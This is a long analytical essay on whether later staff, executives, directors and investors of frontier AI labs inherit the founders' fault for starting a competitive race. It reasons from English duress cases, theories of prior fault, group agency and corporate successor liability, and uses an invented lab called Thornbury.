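# Do later employees, executives and investors of AI labs inherit the founders' prior fault?

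## What excuse is at stake, and how could the founders have lost it?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable AI systems of their day. Some of their leaders warn that such systems could do catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. The companies keep building them, and often defend this by saying that rivals would build the same systems anyway, perhaps with less care. In this report, the race excuse is the claim that a lab, or someone in it, may build dangerous AI, or is not to blame for building it, because rivals would build it anyway. A racing lab is a company that develops frontier AI at a pace that its rivals largely set.

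Critics reply that the founders of these labs helped to start the race, so they cannot now use its pressure as an excuse. But many of the people who work at racing labs, run them, oversee them or own shares in them are later joiners, who took a position or a stake after the founders had entered the race. It is not obvious whether the critics' reply applies to them.

### The plea as lab leaders make it

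Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, has made this plea in writing several times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he describes a dilemma in which holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits, or just leave AI to authoritarian governments, and rushing ahead would be reckless. He writes that Anthropic looked for a middle way, which was to build carefully, succeed commercially, and get rivals to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

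In the September essay, Amodei asks the whole industry to slow down, so it would be unfair to read his argument as a plea for full speed. He also commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever other companies do. Under his plan, limits on the pace of progress need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. The race excuse covers only those limits, which Anthropic says it cannot achieve alone.

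The most formal version of the excuse is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that under the original policy Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company replaced that approach, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the result could be "a world that is less safe". The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says that it looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore rests on a pressure that Anthropic expects, which is a weaker justification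 than a pressure it already faces.

### Justification and excuse

The term "race excuse" covers two different claims, which criminal lawyers distinguish as justification and excuse. Someone with a justification did something the law normally forbids, but was right to do it because the benefit outweighed the harm. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), the American criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson gives the example of a person who destroys one house to stop a fire from consuming a whole town. Someone with an excuse did the wrong thing and caused a net harm, but under conditions in which nobody can fairly hold him responsible.

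Necessity, the defence that the act was the lesser of two evils, is normally a justification. Duress, the defence that a person committed a crime because of a threat, is an excuse. English law requires a threat of death or serious injury, strong enough to overcome ordinary powers of resistance. The legal guide *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law* notes that the defence is commonly described as a "concession to human frailty". The distinction between necessity and duress is blurred because English courts also accept duress of circumstances, where the pressure comes from events and nobody orders the crime. Lawyers often call this "necessity by another name".

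No English court would accept the race excuse as duress, because neither a rival's product launch nor bankruptcy is a threat of death. Duress is still a useful model, since it is the part of the law that deals most thoroughly with people who do harm under pressure, and with which of them brought that pressure on themselves.

Amodei and Anthropic mostly argue from necessity, saying that the world does better if a careful company stays near the front. "We had no choice" is closer to duress, and in conversation people switch between the two without noticing. The difference matters a great deal for later joiners, because necessity justifies the act, while duress only excuses the person who was under pressure. Anyone who helps with a justified act can share the justification. If it is right, all things considered, for a founder to train a dangerous model, then it is presumably right for an engineer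 to help him. But if it is wrong for the founder to train the model and unbearable pressure excuses him, the engineer needs an excuse of her own.

### Prior fault

Prior fault is earlier blameworthy conduct that put a person in the situation he now cites as an excuse or justification. In a footnote, Robinson describes a speeding driver who must either hit two pedestrians or veer into a grocery store. He veers, which is the right choice at that moment. But he lacked a better option only because he was speeding, and it would be strange if that let him escape liability for the damage. Robinson would hold him liable for reckless destruction of property.

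Legal systems and legal theorists reach that sort of result in different ways. According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), the criminal law mostly denies the defence to someone who contrived it, on the principle that he has "unclean hands", while most theorists would let him keep the defence and punish him for contriving it.

Robinson sides with the theorists, and much of his article criticizes the statutes. He found that some American states denied a defence to anyone who had contributed to the emergency, even blamelessly. Others denied it to anyone at fault, regardless of how serious the fault was. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, handled the problem differently for each of the five defences he examined. For duress, a person who recklessly put himself where coercion was likely lost the defence completely, while a person who did so negligently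 lost it only for crimes that require only negligence. Robinson thought this too crude, because a person can be reckless about being coerced without being reckless about being coerced into hurting somebody.

The statutes also did not specify what the fault had to be about. In Robinson's example, a camper van with a defective muffler starts a forest fire, and the van's owner burns a field as a firebreak to save a town. He may have been careless about the muffler, the spark, the fire, or the chance that he would end up having to burn someone's field.

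His own proposal is to judge each act as of the time it was done. The owner keeps his defence for burning the field, but he may still be liable for the earlier act that started the forest fire, depending on his state of mind when he did it. If he started the fire to get a pretext for burning his enemy's farm, that earlier act makes him liable for intentionally destroying the farm. If he merely saw a risk that somebody would have to burn it, he is liable for recklessness. If he could not have foreseen any of this, he is liable only for whatever existing offence, if any, the first act amounted to.

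Robinson gives two reasons for leaving the later defence in place, and both matter for people who arrive late. Removing it would discourage the one person on the spot from saving the town. It would also mean that two people could burn the same field side by side, for the same good reason, and only one of them would be committing arson. The neighbour who arrives with a torch after the forest is already burning is the closest parallel in Robinson's article to a later joiner, and he acts lawfully.

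The same treatment works for duress. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2013) imagines Frank, who wants Frida dead but fears a conviction. Frank knows that the Mob also wants her dead, so he visits its headquarters hoping that someone there will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. Someone does, and he kills her. Alexander says that Frank should have the excuse of duress for the killing itself, but that he is guilty of purposeful homicide for making the visit.

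Critics of the labs make a milder version of this charge. They say the founders chose to enter, could see that another well-funded competitor would make everyone hurry, and now use that hurry as an excuse. Amodei himself grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei worries about. The accusation is now common enough to appear in a news headline, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. If the critics are right, the founders lose the race excuse under the usual legal approach. Under Robinson's approach, they keep whatever defence they have for today's work but answer for having helped to create the emergency. Founders dispute the criticism, and Amodei claims that a company run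 as he intended would leave the world at less risk than if it did not exist. This report assumes for the sake of argument that the critics are right, because the question about later joiners only arises if they are.

### What might pass to someone who came later

A similar difficulty has already come up in a real dispute, over Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky advocated for that decision, but as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was not at the company when it made the commitments. He is therefore speaking for a company whose commitments he did not make. The founders' case differs in that it concerns starting a race rather than breaking commitments.

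Two intuitions conflict here. One is that fault is personal, so someone who was a student in 2021 is not at fault for what the founders started that year. The other is that a lab should not be able to regain its excuse by changing its staff. On this view, if a founder cannot cite the race as an excuse for a model, his replacement should not be able to cite it for the same model.

It helps to ask what exactly the newcomer is supposed to inherit. Go back to the speeding car, and suppose that the driver collapses and his passenger grabs the wheel. She might conceivably take over any of three things:

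- blame for starting, which in the car means blame for the speeding up to that moment;
- loss of the excuse for what she does now, so that she could not defend swerving into the shop;
- duties to repair or withdraw, such as braking, or helping to pay for the damage.

Most people, I suspect, would be a poor jury if they convicted her of the speeding, and they would let her defend the swerve.

 She should still brake. And if she keeps her foot down for another ten miles, the speed is hers, whoever chose it first.

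Inherited fault is prior fault that counts against someone although another person committed it. Fresh fault is prior fault that a later joiner commits personally, by joining or by staying. The passenger who drives on at the same speed has fresh fault, so we can blame her without a theory of inheritance. The voluntary association rule in English duress law also concerns fresh fault, since it denies the defence to people who freely joined a violent gang.

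The founders could have one of the three items without the others. On Robinson's approach, there is almost no loss of the excuse to inherit, because if the founders never lost their defence for today's conduct, they have no such loss to pass on, and only the blame for starting remains. A duty may arise separately, from having created a danger. Alexander imagines Alice, who blows up a dam to flood Ben's farm and then has to divert the river onto the farm to save a town. He says she arguably has a duty to rescue the town because she put it in danger. Robinson likewise thinks that a person who starts a forest fire may have a duty to stop it because he created the danger. This reason does not apply to someone who created no danger, so if a later joiner has a duty to repair the founders' damage or to withdraw from the race, it must come from something else, perhaps the office she holds or the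 profit she takes.

### An invented lab and four people who come to it

Take an invented company, Thornbury. Three researchers founded it in 2021. They told their first backers that a new competitor would push the existing labs to move faster, and they went ahead. By 2026 Thornbury is a racing lab and the founders have left its management. It is about to train a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous, and its public defence is that two rivals will have an equivalent within months. Four newcomers arrive that year:

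- An engineer comes straight from her doctorate. She writes training code, has no say over what the company trains or releases, and could find a good job elsewhere within weeks.
- A chief executive comes from a shipping firm to replace the last founder. He can postpone the training run, though the board can dismiss him for it.
- An outside director, a retired health regulator, has one vote of seven on the board and depends on management for most of what she knows.
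- A pension fund buys slightly less than one per cent of the shares. It can vote them or sell them, and it has no seat on the board.

None of the four had anything to do with Thornbury in 2021. All of them knew, when they came, that it was racing.

The company's plea that "the lab had no choice" is easily confused with the personal plea that "I had no choice". Suppose that a pause by Thornbury really would only hand the lead to somebody worse. The company's plea would then stand, but the engineer's personal plea would fail because she could still resign and work elsewhere. Now suppose instead that Thornbury has a comfortable lead and could easily wait six months, so the company's plea fails. If the outside director argued for waiting and lost the vote six to one, she can truthfully say that she could not stop the run, although she would still have to explain why she kept her seat.

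The chief executive is harder to classify because he makes both pleas at once. When he says "we had no choice," he speaks for Thornbury, whose options have depended partly on him since he took office.

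## Does duress law pass one person's fault to another?

For decades, English judges have dealt with people who did harm under pressure from a group that others had set up before they joined. Judges often refuse them the defence of duress under the voluntary association rule, which bars the defence if the defendant freely joined or stayed with people from whom he foresaw, or should have foreseen, threats of violence. In the leading cases, the defence always fails because of something the newcomer himself did, knew or ought to have known. If criminal law held newcomers responsible for the founders' fault anywhere, one would expect it to do so in these cases.

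### From a paramilitary organisation to a shoplifting gang

The modern rule starts in Northern Ireland, with *R v Fitzpatrick* (1977). Fitzpatrick had joined the IRA willingly and took part in a robbery in which a man died. He said that he had tried to leave and that other members had threatened him to keep him in. The appeal court refused him the defence of duress, even if he had really wanted to leave. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, summarises the principle. Someone who joins an illegal organisation with criminal objectives and coercive methods exposes himself voluntarily to compulsion, so he cannot plead that compulsion as a defence for crimes he then commits against his will, or for staying in the organisation unwillingly.

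The deciding fact was that Fitzpatrick had voluntarily joined an organisation that used coercion. The principle does not refer to who founded the organisation, why they did so, or how wicked they were.

*R v Sharp* (1987) confirmed the rule for England. Sharp belonged to a gang that robbed small post offices. He claimed that he wanted to pull out of a raid when he saw the others' guns, and that the leader threatened to shoot him if he did. The leader then killed the man who ran the post office. Lord Lane, then the Lord Chief Justice, set out when a defendant loses the defence of duress, in a passage the Court of Appeal later quoted in *Z, R v* (2003). The defendant must have joined the gang voluntarily, knowing its nature and that its members might press him to commit an offence, and he must still have been an active member when they did. These conditions all concern the defendant himself,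 and most concern what he knew when he joined.

In *R v Shepherd* (1987), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had joined a gang of shoplifters. Some members distracted the shopkeeper while others carried off the goods. Shepherd said that he lost his nerve after the first outing and wanted to stop, but another member threatened him and his family. The trial judge did not let the jury consider duress, because Shepherd had joined a criminal gang voluntarily. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have decided whether Shepherd had taken the risk of this man's violence when he joined. Many criminal ventures involve no violence, and someone who joins one may have no reason to suspect that another member will hurt him for backing out.

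That result is hard to reconcile with inherited fault. If a gang's guilt passed to each recruit, Shepherd's membership of a gang of thieves would have been enough to rule out duress. Instead, two people could join the same gang on the same day, and only the one who hadn't heard about the violent member could rely on the defence.

### How much a joiner has to foresee

After *Shepherd*, judges disagreed about what the defendant had to foresee. The Court of Appeal describes two conflicting decisions from 1999. In *Baker and Ward*, two cannabis dealers who had failed to pay for a £10,000 supply said that their creditors then forced them to rob a superstore. The court held on appeal that men who join a drug-dealing group lose the defence only if they knew that the group might force them into crimes of the type charged. In *Heath*, a heroin user who owed his supplier £1,500 agreed under threat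 to act as a courier. The court held that he lost the defence because he had exposed himself to violence by running up the debt, whether or not he expected anyone to demand a crime of him.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, settled the matter in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), which gives the facts as Hasan told them. He had worked as a driver and minder for Claire Taeger, who ran an escort agency. In the summer of 1999 Frank Sullivan, who had a reputation for violence and drug dealing, became her boyfriend and new minder. Hasan's work dried up, and he left after a row that autumn. In January 2000, carrying a knife, he broke into the house of a man who had once telephoned the agency and tried to rob the safe. He said that Sullivan had boasted to him of three murders, then ambushed him outside his home and told him that he and his family would suffer if he refused to do it. The trial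 judge told the jury that the defence of duress failed if Hasan had voluntarily put himself where he knew he was likely to face threats, and they convicted him.

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the judge had not asked whether Hasan knew that he might be threatened into committing a crime of this sort. The court gave the example of a man who joins a gang of pickpockets. He might well expect threats to make him keep picking pockets, but that seemed a poor reason to deny him the defence if the gang unexpectedly forced him into an armed robbery. Robinson had made much the same complaint about the American codes.

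The Lords restored the conviction. Lord Bingham, who gave the main speech, held that a defendant cannot rely on duress if he chose to associate with criminals and foresaw, or a reasonable person who knew what he knew would have foreseen, that this exposed him to "any compulsion by threats of violence". He need not have foreseen being forced to commit a crime, let alone the one he committed.

Lord Bingham thought the fault lay in the defendant's own act of surrender. He reasoned that once a defendant has "voluntarily surrendered his will to the domination of another" (quoted in e-lawresources' *R v Hasan [2005] 2 WLR 709 House of Lords*), it should not matter how the other person uses that power. His other reason was that, as a matter of policy, the law ought to discourage people from associating with known criminals.

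Lord Bingham's rule does not extend to inherited fault. A defendant can lose the defence through mere carelessness, but that still depends on what this defendant should have foreseen. The policy reason for the rule could support going further, since people would presumably be slower to join a gang if joining made them share the fault for what it had already done.

In *Hasan*, the man who made the threats, Sullivan, was the newcomer. Hasan's lawyer argued on appeal that Hasan had never chosen to join Sullivan, because Sullivan had joined Taeger's business when Hasan was already there. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, though it allowed the appeal on other grounds. The order in which the men joined did not matter, because all three had belonged to the same organisation for a while, and Hasan had reason to know that organised prostitution usually carries a risk of violence.

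### People who stay, and company that is not criminal

Lord Bingham's fuller statement of the rule, as quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016), covers a person who "voluntarily becomes or remains associated" with criminals when he knows, or ought to know, that they or their associates may use compulsion on him. The words "or remains" mean that a recruit who was innocent on his first day can lose the defence later. If he joins in January, learns in March that his associates break people's legs, and is still with them in June, he cannot rely on having been ignorant when he joined.

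"Voluntarily" presumably applies to staying as well as to joining, which complicates the cases of people who try to leave. Fitzpatrick said he had tried, but this didn't help him because he had already lost the defence by knowingly joining. A man who joins in reasonable ignorance, and whom the gang then holds by threats, is closer to Shepherd. Hasan said that he had broken off contact and that Sullivan kept finding him. The trial judge mentioned this to the jury as something to weigh, and did not treat the earlier association as decisive.

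The other wording comes from the Court of Appeal's *Ali, R. v* (2008). Israr Ali and another man took a car for a test drive, the other man held a knife to the seller's throat, and Ali drove the car away. Ali said he had acted out of fear of Bilal Hussein, a man he had known for years, who had beaten him with a baseball bat and ordered him to take part. Ali's family had told him to keep away from Hussein because, his brother testified, Hussein did not have a job.

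The trial judge had told the jury that someone who chooses to join "very bad company" cannot complain if he is then forced to do things. Ali's lawyer objected that a jury might think an idle friend was bad company, and argued that Ali should lose the defence only if he knew that Hussein was engaged in crime. The Court of Appeal agreed that "bad company" alone would not have been enough. But the judge had gone on to explain that he meant people who Ali should have realised might threaten him with violence, and the court held that this was correct. The test is whether the defendant should have foreseen the risk of violent threats, not what kind of activity the threatener was engaged in. The court did remark that people who threaten violence nearly always turn out to be criminals.

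After *Ali*, a defendant can lose the defence of duress even if his companions were not criminals, and he does not always lose it if they were. Shepherd's companions were criminals, yet he still had a case to put to a jury. Someone whose friend was plainly violent but had committed no crime might not have one. The judges in *Ali* may have gone further than they were entitled to, because Lord Bingham's own answer refers to others "engaged in criminal activity", and the Crown Prosecution Service kept those words when it summarised the rule ten years later. If *Ali* is right, people who join a lawful organisation, such as a racing lab, are not exempt from the rule merely because the organisation is lawful.

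### A murdered friend's debt

Of these cases, *Brandford* comes closest to inherited fault. In August 2014 police stopped a car that Dean Alford was driving in Portsmouth. His 18-year-old girlfriend, Olivia Brandford, sat beside him with 121 wraps of crack cocaine and heroin hidden inside her body. Alford helped run a London network that sold drugs in Portsmouth and mostly used teenagers as couriers.

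Brandford's defence was that Alford had broken down the night before and told her that he had inherited a debt from his friend Gus Allman, who had been murdered that February, and that people were now forcing him to sell drugs. He said his life would be in danger if he lost any of them. She said she carried some because there was too much for him to carry alone.

The debt and the trouble that came with it had passed from Allman to Alford, and the trouble then passed to Brandford. According to the judgment, the Crown argued that the threat was not immediate and that Brandford was more than a dealer's girlfriend, since she had bought the latex gloves and watched Alford pack the drugs. It did not argue that she inherited Alford's fault. That argument would have been easy to make: Alford had brought the threats on himself by dealing drugs with Allman, so Brandford, who relied on threats made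 to him, could be in no better position.

The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, mainly because Brandford had heard of the threats only from Alford. The Court of Appeal rejected this reason because a gang leader's threat can be real even when a messenger delivers it. The appeal judges assumed in her favour that she reasonably believed someone was threatening Alford with serious violence, and they accepted that threats to him and his family were close enough to her to count. So pressure on one person can support another person's defence. But the judges decided that no reasonable jury could have accepted Brandford's defence on her own evidence.

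The judges gave two grounds. First, the threat was not immediate. Brandford heard about it on 26 August and carried the drugs on the 27th. Between those dates, she went out alone to buy the gloves, suggested going to the police, and wondered whether her father could pay the men off. On the way to Portsmouth, the couple stopped at a house where Alford got rid of the drugs he was carrying, but she kept hers. Nobody was guarding her at any point. Second, the judges inferred that she had acted out of love, infatuation or pressure from Alford, none of which amounts to duress.

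The other ground was voluntary association. In January, several young men had attacked Alford with pepper spray and brandished knives while Brandford was in another room of the flat. Allman was murdered in February, and in June a man stabbed Alford in the street. The judges reasoned that if these events had not frightened Brandford much, it was fanciful to say that hearing they were connected had suddenly compelled her to carry drugs. If the events were too serious to brush aside, the judges thought she must have understood the risk of coercion among such people, yet she had remained Alford's partner. She also knew that he had a conviction for dealing in Class A drugs, the most serious category.

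The plea therefore failed because there was no immediate threat and because Brandford had chosen to associate with Alford and his circle. The appeal judges mentioned the inherited debt as part of her story, but it was not among their reasons for rejecting the plea. They considered Alford's choices only as facts about the company she was keeping. They never said that he had forfeited the defence and that she must therefore forfeit it too. The trial judge had let the jury consider his plea of duress, which they rejected, but had kept hers from them. The appeal judges admitted that this might look odd, and expressed no view on whether his should have gone to the jury.

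The dilemma is not conclusive. Brandford's lawyer argued that Brandford understood how dangerous these people were only on the last night, when she connected the separate incidents. That seems possible. Three unconnected misfortunes are less alarming than three attacks in one campaign, and an 18-year-old who half believed her boyfriend's explanations might have been uneasy in July and terrified in August. But if the court judged her too hastily, its mistake was about what she ought to have realised, not about whose fault counted.

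The sentences also show that a latecomer could be guilty of joining the conspiracy without being punished for everything it had done before she joined. The prosecution said Brandford was guilty even if she had learned of the conspiracy only the night before, because she had assisted it by agreeing to carry the drugs. The jury convicted her on the same two counts as Alford, who had been involved far longer. But the trial judge gave Alford eleven years and Brandford 28 months, which the Court of Appeal cut to 21. The court noted that she was very young, had taken part only once, and had done so as Alford's dupe or under some pressure from him. Alford was also an organiser with previous convictions, so the difference in their sentences was not only because he joined earlier.

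### The American version

Under section 2.09(2) of the Model Penal Code, discussed earlier in connection with Robinson, an actor loses the defence if he "recklessly placed himself" in a situation where duress was probable. The section does not mention gangs or associates. Recklessness in the Code means consciously disregarding a risk, so for most serious crimes a person who failed to see the danger keeps the defence, even if he should have seen it.

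On this point the Code is a good deal more lenient than *Hasan*. A man who should have realised that his friends might threaten him, but did not, could plead duress to a robbery under the Code but not in England. The Code also bars the defence only if duress was "probable", while in England a "risk" of it is enough. But both rules concern how the defendant came to be in the situation, not who created it before he got there.

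### Is the rule too harsh on partners and families?

Baroness Hale, one of the five judges in *Hasan*, thought that Lord Bingham's rule denied the defence to too many people. Her example was a battered wife who knows that she risks violence if she stays, but who may have no reason to expect her husband to use her fear to make her commit crimes. Baroness Hale would have refused the defence only if the defendant could foresee being compelled to commit crimes of some kind. She also doubted that the rule should apply to close personal and family relationships at all. She distinguished people who choose to join gangs from someone who came to know the threatener for quite different reasons and then found it hard to get away.

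The objective test makes the difficulty worse, because a jury may think a sensible outsider would have foreseen what a frightened woman inside the relationship could not. Elkington's *Allowing a Defence to Those Who Commit Crime Under Coercive Control* argues more broadly that abused women whose partners coerce them into crime have no adequate defence. The courts have defined duress in a way that excludes these women, and Parliament has repealed the defence of marital coercion without replacing it.

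The reply is that judges have reason to keep duress narrow, because it is a complete defence: a defendant who raises it is acquitted unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. Lord Bingham also thought the objective test would make little difference in practice, because a jury that finds a man ought to have seen the danger will seldom believe that he missed it. The trial judge in *Brandford* worried that a wider defence would encourage dealers to dupe their girlfriends into carrying drugs. Judges can still take pressure into account in sentencing, as the Court of Appeal did for Brandford. Parliament has also created a separate defence for victims of slavery and trafficking, though not everyone coerced by a violent partner will qualify.

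This reply is much weaker when the defendant is somebody's wife than when he is a gang recruit. A young man can decide not to join a gang because the law will be hard on him if he does. People don't choose whom to love with the law of duress in mind, and they don't choose the family they are born into at all. A lighter sentence is also poor compensation for someone who should not have been convicted. Baroness Hale's narrower rule seems better to me for such cases, though it would probably not have saved Brandford, who still had to show an immediate threat.

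Both sides of this argument judge a person by her own choice, not by inherited fault. They disagree about how freely she must have chosen her associates, and how much she must have been able to foresee, before that choice counts against her. Baroness Hale's distinction is also relevant to people who join AI labs later, since most of them chose their organisation, as a gang recruit does, rather than being born or married into it.

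### Association as evidence

Other people's past conduct enters these cases as evidence of what the defendant knew and should have foreseen. Brandford did not stab anyone or murder Allman, but those events counted against her because she knew about them, and anyone who knew about them should have seen what might follow. A group's history can count against a new recruit in the same way. The worse the record and the better known it is, the harder it is for him to say that the pressure surprised him.

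Under the voluntary association rule, a recruit's fault is fresh rather than inherited. If fault passed from founders to recruits, something the founders had done in secret would count against a recruit. Under the rule it does not, unless he ought to have discovered it. A gang's violent beginnings would not matter either if it had long since become harmless, because a recruit would have no threats to foresee. And someone who joined a gang with a blameless past would still lose the defence if its present members were plainly dangerous.

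Excuses do not pass between people either. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that a person who helps with a crime can be guilty of the full offence even if the person who carried it out has the defence of duress. The helper needs her own excuse, as the engineer at Thornbury would. It would be strange if she could not rely on the other person's excuse but could lose her own because of his fault.

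The English rule comes close to inheritance in one respect. Because the test is objective, a recruit can lose the defence over a notorious record that he never heard of. The court's reason is that he should have looked into whom he was joining, though he may feel blamed for his predecessors. He can answer by showing that a reasonable person in his place would have found nothing.

These defendants were all individuals charged with their own crimes, and no court had to decide whether a gang was still the same gang after replacing its members. That question does arise for companies, and courts decide it under the law of successor liability, which is quite different from duress law.

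## Does a company's blame survive when its people change?

Thornbury's founders have left its management, and in ten years most of the people they hired may have gone too. If "Thornbury" is only a name for whoever currently works there, the company stopped being to blame for starting the race when the founders left its management. But if Thornbury is an agent in its own right, it is the same agent that entered the race in 2021, and doing so was its own prior fault. The company's plea would then fail for the same reason as the founders', even if everyone now working there were blameless.

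### A board that decides what most of its members reject

A group agent is an organisation with its own decision procedures. Some philosophers hold that we can blame such an organisation as a single agent. In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people who compose them.

Their argument draws on a puzzle about voting. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a version set in a court. Three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. The appellant should get one if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or somebody forced him to confess. One judge thinks only that the evidence was inadmissible, another thinks only that the confession was forced, and the third thinks neither. So two of the three favour a retrial. But if the judges vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail by two votes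 to one, and the appellant gets no retrial.

The same thing could happen at Thornbury. Suppose a committee of three directors decides on training runs, and its rule is to go ahead if both rivals are within six months of an equivalent model and Thornbury's safeguards are adequate.

| | Are rivals close? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Should the run go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
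| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, so under its own rule the committee must start the run, although two of its three members think it should not. The committee could instead vote directly on the run and cancel it, but it would then be on record as holding that both conditions were met, that the run should go ahead if they were met, and that the run should not go ahead. Nobody can plan around a committee that contradicts itself like this. To act consistently, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that we cannot understand the group just by adding up its members' opinions.

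The votes could also be spread over a year. In March the committee resolves that rivals are close, and in June that the safeguards are adequate. The retired health regulator joins in July. When the training run comes up in September, the answer follows from two decisions made before she joined. The committee can reopen them, but until it does, they commit Thornbury whoever the committee's members are. A company can therefore be one agent over time in roughly the way a person is, because its earlier decisions settle what it is committed to now.

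An agent can be blamed only if, besides being consistent, it can recognise a reason against what it is doing and stop. Thornbury seems to qualify, since it employs safety staff to find such reasons and its board can cancel a training run.

### The sceptic's reply

Critics such as Moen accept the voting puzzle's result, that people with consistent opinions can form a group with inconsistent ones, but deny that this shows the group is a real agent. Such a critic might argue from the committee's table. Director B wants to stop the run. If she can guess how the others will vote, she can vote that rivals are not close, which she doesn't believe, and that condition then fails by two votes to one. One director's tactics would then explain what looks like the committee's own reasoning.

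Flanagan (2017) argues that List and Pettit rely on an unstated and false premise, that members' attitudes need not determine a group's intention through a rule such as majority voting. Without this premise, he argues, the voting results show only that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object to the axioms behind List and Pettit's argument, which they think do not naturally describe how groups behave.

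Other sceptics are more concerned with blame than with agency. The American law professor Albert Alschuler, whom Mihailis Diamantis quotes in *Successor Identity* (2019), says that blaming a corporation is no more sensible than blaming a dagger or a fountain pen. Common-law courts once did proceed against trees and carts that had been involved in a person's death. A practical objection is that a company cannot go to prison, and when it pays a fine the money comes from shareholders, and sometimes indirectly from employees, most of whom did nothing wrong.

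A lab that wants to use the race excuse cannot easily take the sceptic's side, however, because if Thornbury is not the sort of thing that can be blamed, it can't be excused either. "The lab had no choice" would then be shorthand for several people's individual excuses, and each person would have to justify her own. Someone who offers the excuse on the company's behalf assumes that the company makes choices, and it is hard to see why a company that makes choices now should have no responsibility for those it made in 2021.

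Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but courts have still had to deal with companies that change. Most legal scholars, according to Diamantis, regard corporate personhood as a useful fiction anyway.

### The American rule

Diamantis begins his article with a line from a 1944 dissent by Justice Robert Jackson, that guilt is "personal and not inheritable". He thinks American law ignores this principle when the criminal is a company. Under successor liability, a company formed or enlarged by a merger, purchase or division is liable for its predecessor's wrongs. According to Diamantis, American law always applies this rule to crimes.

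American courts hold a company liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, even if those employees have since left. Prosecutors relied on the acts of former officers when they charged Volkswagen over its emissions fraud. A change of owners does not remove liability, because a company is a separate legal person from its shareholders. Nor does improving the company's internal procedures for preventing and detecting offences, though prosecutors may be more lenient if it does so.

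A merger could once end the prosecution of a company that dissolved in it, because courts compared a company's dissolution to a person's death. Courts and legislatures later borrowed a rule from civil law, where it protected creditors, and the company that emerges from a merger is now liable for its predecessors' crimes as well as their debts. Diamantis expects that when a company splits in two, both halves remain liable.

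His own evidence shows that "always" is a little too strong. A buyer that takes only a company's assets usually leaves the liabilities with the seller, and only a minority of American jurisdictions make an exception for sales that amount to a merger. His view of splits is partly a prediction. He also cites a 2015 article whose author found that no federal court had ever analysed successor liability for crimes.

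The civil origin of the rule is a better reason for caution. The rule was designed to make sure that creditors get paid, whether or not the company that owes them is blameworthy, so it is poor evidence about who deserves blame.

### Economic continuity in Europe

European courts have reached a similar result by a route that pays more attention to whether the successor is really somebody else.

The European Union's competition rules apply to "undertakings", which are businesses considered as economic units, regardless of which legal persons own them. Liability can pass to whoever takes over the business, a principle lawyers call economic continuity. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice allowed the authorities to penalise a state-owned tobacco company for the whole of a cartel in the Italian cigarette market, although another state body had run the business when the cartel began. In 2019 the court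 held that firms which had bought and dissolved members of a Finnish asphalt cartel, and had carried on their trade, could owe damages to a city that claimed it had overpaid.

French courts fined a company for the commercial practices of another company that it had absorbed. In *Carrefour France v France* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered the objection that this punished one person for another's act, and found no violation. According to *Succession in criminal matters*, a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the judges reasoned that after such a merger the absorbing company is not truly "other" than the absorbed one.

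The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, used to hold that a company could not be prosecuted for the offences of a company it had absorbed. The French Penal Code makes people answerable only for their own acts, and the court treated a merger as the death of the accused company. It reversed its position in November 2020, in a case about a warehouse fire. When one joint-stock company absorbs another, French courts may now fine the absorbing company for the absorbed company's offence. The court limited the change to mergers after the ruling, except where the parties had merged to escape prosecution. The absorbing company may use any defence that the absorbed company could have used.

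A Swiss appeal court reasoned similarly on 19 August 2024, when it let a prosecution continue against a bank that had taken over the accused bank. CDBF approves of the decision. Swiss prosecutors must drop a case when a human defendant dies, and they cannot pursue his heirs. But a company that disappears in a merger does not die in the same sense. All the accused bank's customers and business had passed to the acquiring bank, where its activity continued in another form. The ruling was not yet final when CDBF wrote about it, so it is weaker authority than the French decision.

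None of these courts would currently apply its rule to a racing lab, because founding an AI company is not an offence. Their reasoning is still relevant, because the judges looked at whether the business had continued, and staff changes did not affect the result. By that approach, Thornbury's record is its own, because it has been the same legal person since 2021 and does the same work.

But economic continuity is also too crude to settle whether a company is still to blame. If Thornbury kept all its customers but completely changed how it decides what to build, a judge who looked only at customers and business lines could not distinguish it from a lab that had changed nothing.

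### Diamantis's alternative

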